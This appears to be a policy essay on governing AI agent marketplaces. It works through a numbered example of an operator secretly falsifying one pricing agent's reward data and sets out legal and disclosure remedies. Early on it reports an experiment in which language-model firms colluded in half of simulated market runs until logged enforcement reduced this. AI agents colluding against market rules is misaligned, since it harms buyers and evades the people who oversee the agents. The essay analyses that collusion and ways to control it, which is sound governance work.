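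In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Nenad Tomašev and colleagues suggest that designers of agent markets deliberately decide how easily events in those markets can spill over into the human economy. They also consider giving each user's agent the same starting budget so that auctions are fair. A platform could follow this rule and still make the auctions unfair by privately raising one agent's rewards, so the rule would have to cover rewards as well as money.

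*Institutional AI* (2026) tests enforcement in simulated Cournot markets, where language models act as the firms. A public document sets out the permitted behaviour and the penalties, and a separate program applies them and keeps a log. Severe collusion fell from 50% of runs to 5.6% under this system, while a written prohibition in the models' instructions made no reliable difference. A platform governed this way would have to publish its penalties and apply them through the logged system. The experiment tests rules for the agents, but not what happens when the operator of the enforcement program breaks the rules.

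Official guidance from 2026 deals mostly with the agent and the organization that deploys it. Under Singapore's framework for agentic AI, published in January, organizations should limit an agent's powers in advance, make named people accountable and put technical controls in place. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology began an initiative on agent standards in February that includes work on identity and security. Both would help establish who controls an agent. But a platform could follow such guidance and still change an agent's rewards without telling the agent's owner, unless it treated changing the rewards as an action that needs permission.

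### A marketplace that steers one seller

Suppose three sellers on an online marketplace offer similar goods, and each uses a pricing program. Every unit costs a seller 4. A seller that charges p sells 8 − p units, plus 0.4 times the sum of its rivals' prices. Without intervention, all three charge 10, sell 6 units and earn 36 per round.

The operator wants lower prices to attract buyers, and it supplies the sales reports that the programs learn from. In seller 1's reports, it secretly inflates the profit from low prices until the program's best response falls by 1.8. Seller 1's price drops to 8, and its rivals respond by cutting theirs to 9.5.

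| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller 1's profit | 36 | 30.4 | −5.6 |
| Each rival's profit | 36 | 30.25 | −5.75 |
| Buyers' gain | – | – | +19.35 |
| Total | – | – | +2.25 |

The scheme raises total welfare, but false information causes seller 1 to lose money, and each of its rivals loses almost the same amount. In the open version, the operator announces that it will pay seller 1 an extra 3.6 for every unit its price is below 10. An independent auditor checks the reports against real sales and payments, and any seller can challenge the scheme before it starts. Seller 1's program again learns to charge 8, but seller 1 now receives 7.2 per round from the operator and ends up with 37.6.

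The next table applies the existing rules to a private operator.

| Rule | Secret false rewards | Open payment |
|---|---|---|
| State aid | Doesn't apply | Applies only if public money pays for it |
| Market manipulation | Applies only to financial and related markets | The same, with a possible exemption for disclosed practices |
| Bribery | No disloyal person takes a payment | The seller itself accepts the money |
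| Competition law | No agreement to prohibit | An agreement exists, but it lowers prices |
| AI Act, Article 5 | Only if a person is deceived and significantly harmed | No deception |

None of these rules clearly prohibits the secret scheme. Under competition law, the open scheme exposes the operator to more scrutiny because it creates an agreement that a court can examine. A court would probably uphold that agreement, since a price of 8 is still twice the cost of the goods, so a claim of predatory pricing would be weak. If the operator rewarded high prices instead, the difference between the open and secret schemes could matter a great deal.

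Seller 1's best claim against the secret scheme is probably under ordinary contract law or the law of misrepresentation, because its owner received false sales reports. Eisenberg's case differs because he dealt only with code, so there was no person to mislead. If the operator had instead changed a training reward that no person ever saw, the owner would have to find a promise in the contract that the program would serve the seller's interests. The rivals received accurate reports and have no obvious claim in either version.

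Unlike these laws, the right to challenge lets a rival ask why the operator doesn't make the same offer to every seller. If the operator paid each seller 1.2 for every unit of money its price was below 10, all three would charge 9. Buyers would gain 18.3 instead of 19.35, the operator would spend 3.6 per round instead of 7.2, and total welfare would rise by 3.3 instead of 2.25. An operator that had to answer this objection would have a good reason to extend the offer to all three sellers.

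### What disclosure costs

Sellers who know about a scheme in advance can prepare for it. Suppose the operator measures price cuts from seller 1's price in the week before the scheme begins. If the operator announces this early enough, seller 1 can charge 11 that week instead of 10. It then loses 1 per round for that week but gains an extra 3.6 per round for as long as the scheme lasts. The operator can publish the whole formula and still prevent this by measuring cuts from 10, a price already on record.

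Full disclosure has other drawbacks that are harder to remove. It would let seller 1 hold out for the operator's maximum payment, and a dishonest seller would learn exactly which patterns make the auditor suspicious and could stay just outside them. Announcing how every program responds to its rivals might also help the sellers keep prices high together. After *Eturas*, if an operator sends all its sellers a message about future prices, their separate decisions could become evidence of a concerted practice.

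However, keeping the formula secret protects the scheme less than it seems to, because a program that experiments with prices will tend to find one that pays unusually well anyway. The program is unlikely to discover by trial and error a trick that requires planning ahead, such as raising the price before the scheme starts. Disclosing the formula therefore does the most harm when the agents, or their owners, can plan.

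The rules on supporting share prices suggest a workable compromise, which is to disclose the programme to everyone and the individual trades to the regulator. The marketplace operator could publish the aim, the payment formula, the eligible sellers and the end date before the scheme begins. The auditor would also see the spending limit, the tests for cheating and every change to a program's rewards, and could publish them once the scheme has ended. Seller 1 could still exploit a badly written formula, but the operator would see the cost in its own accounts and could stop paying. Under the secret scheme, the cost of 5.6 per round falls on a seller who doesn't know about the scheme and so wouldn't try to stop it.
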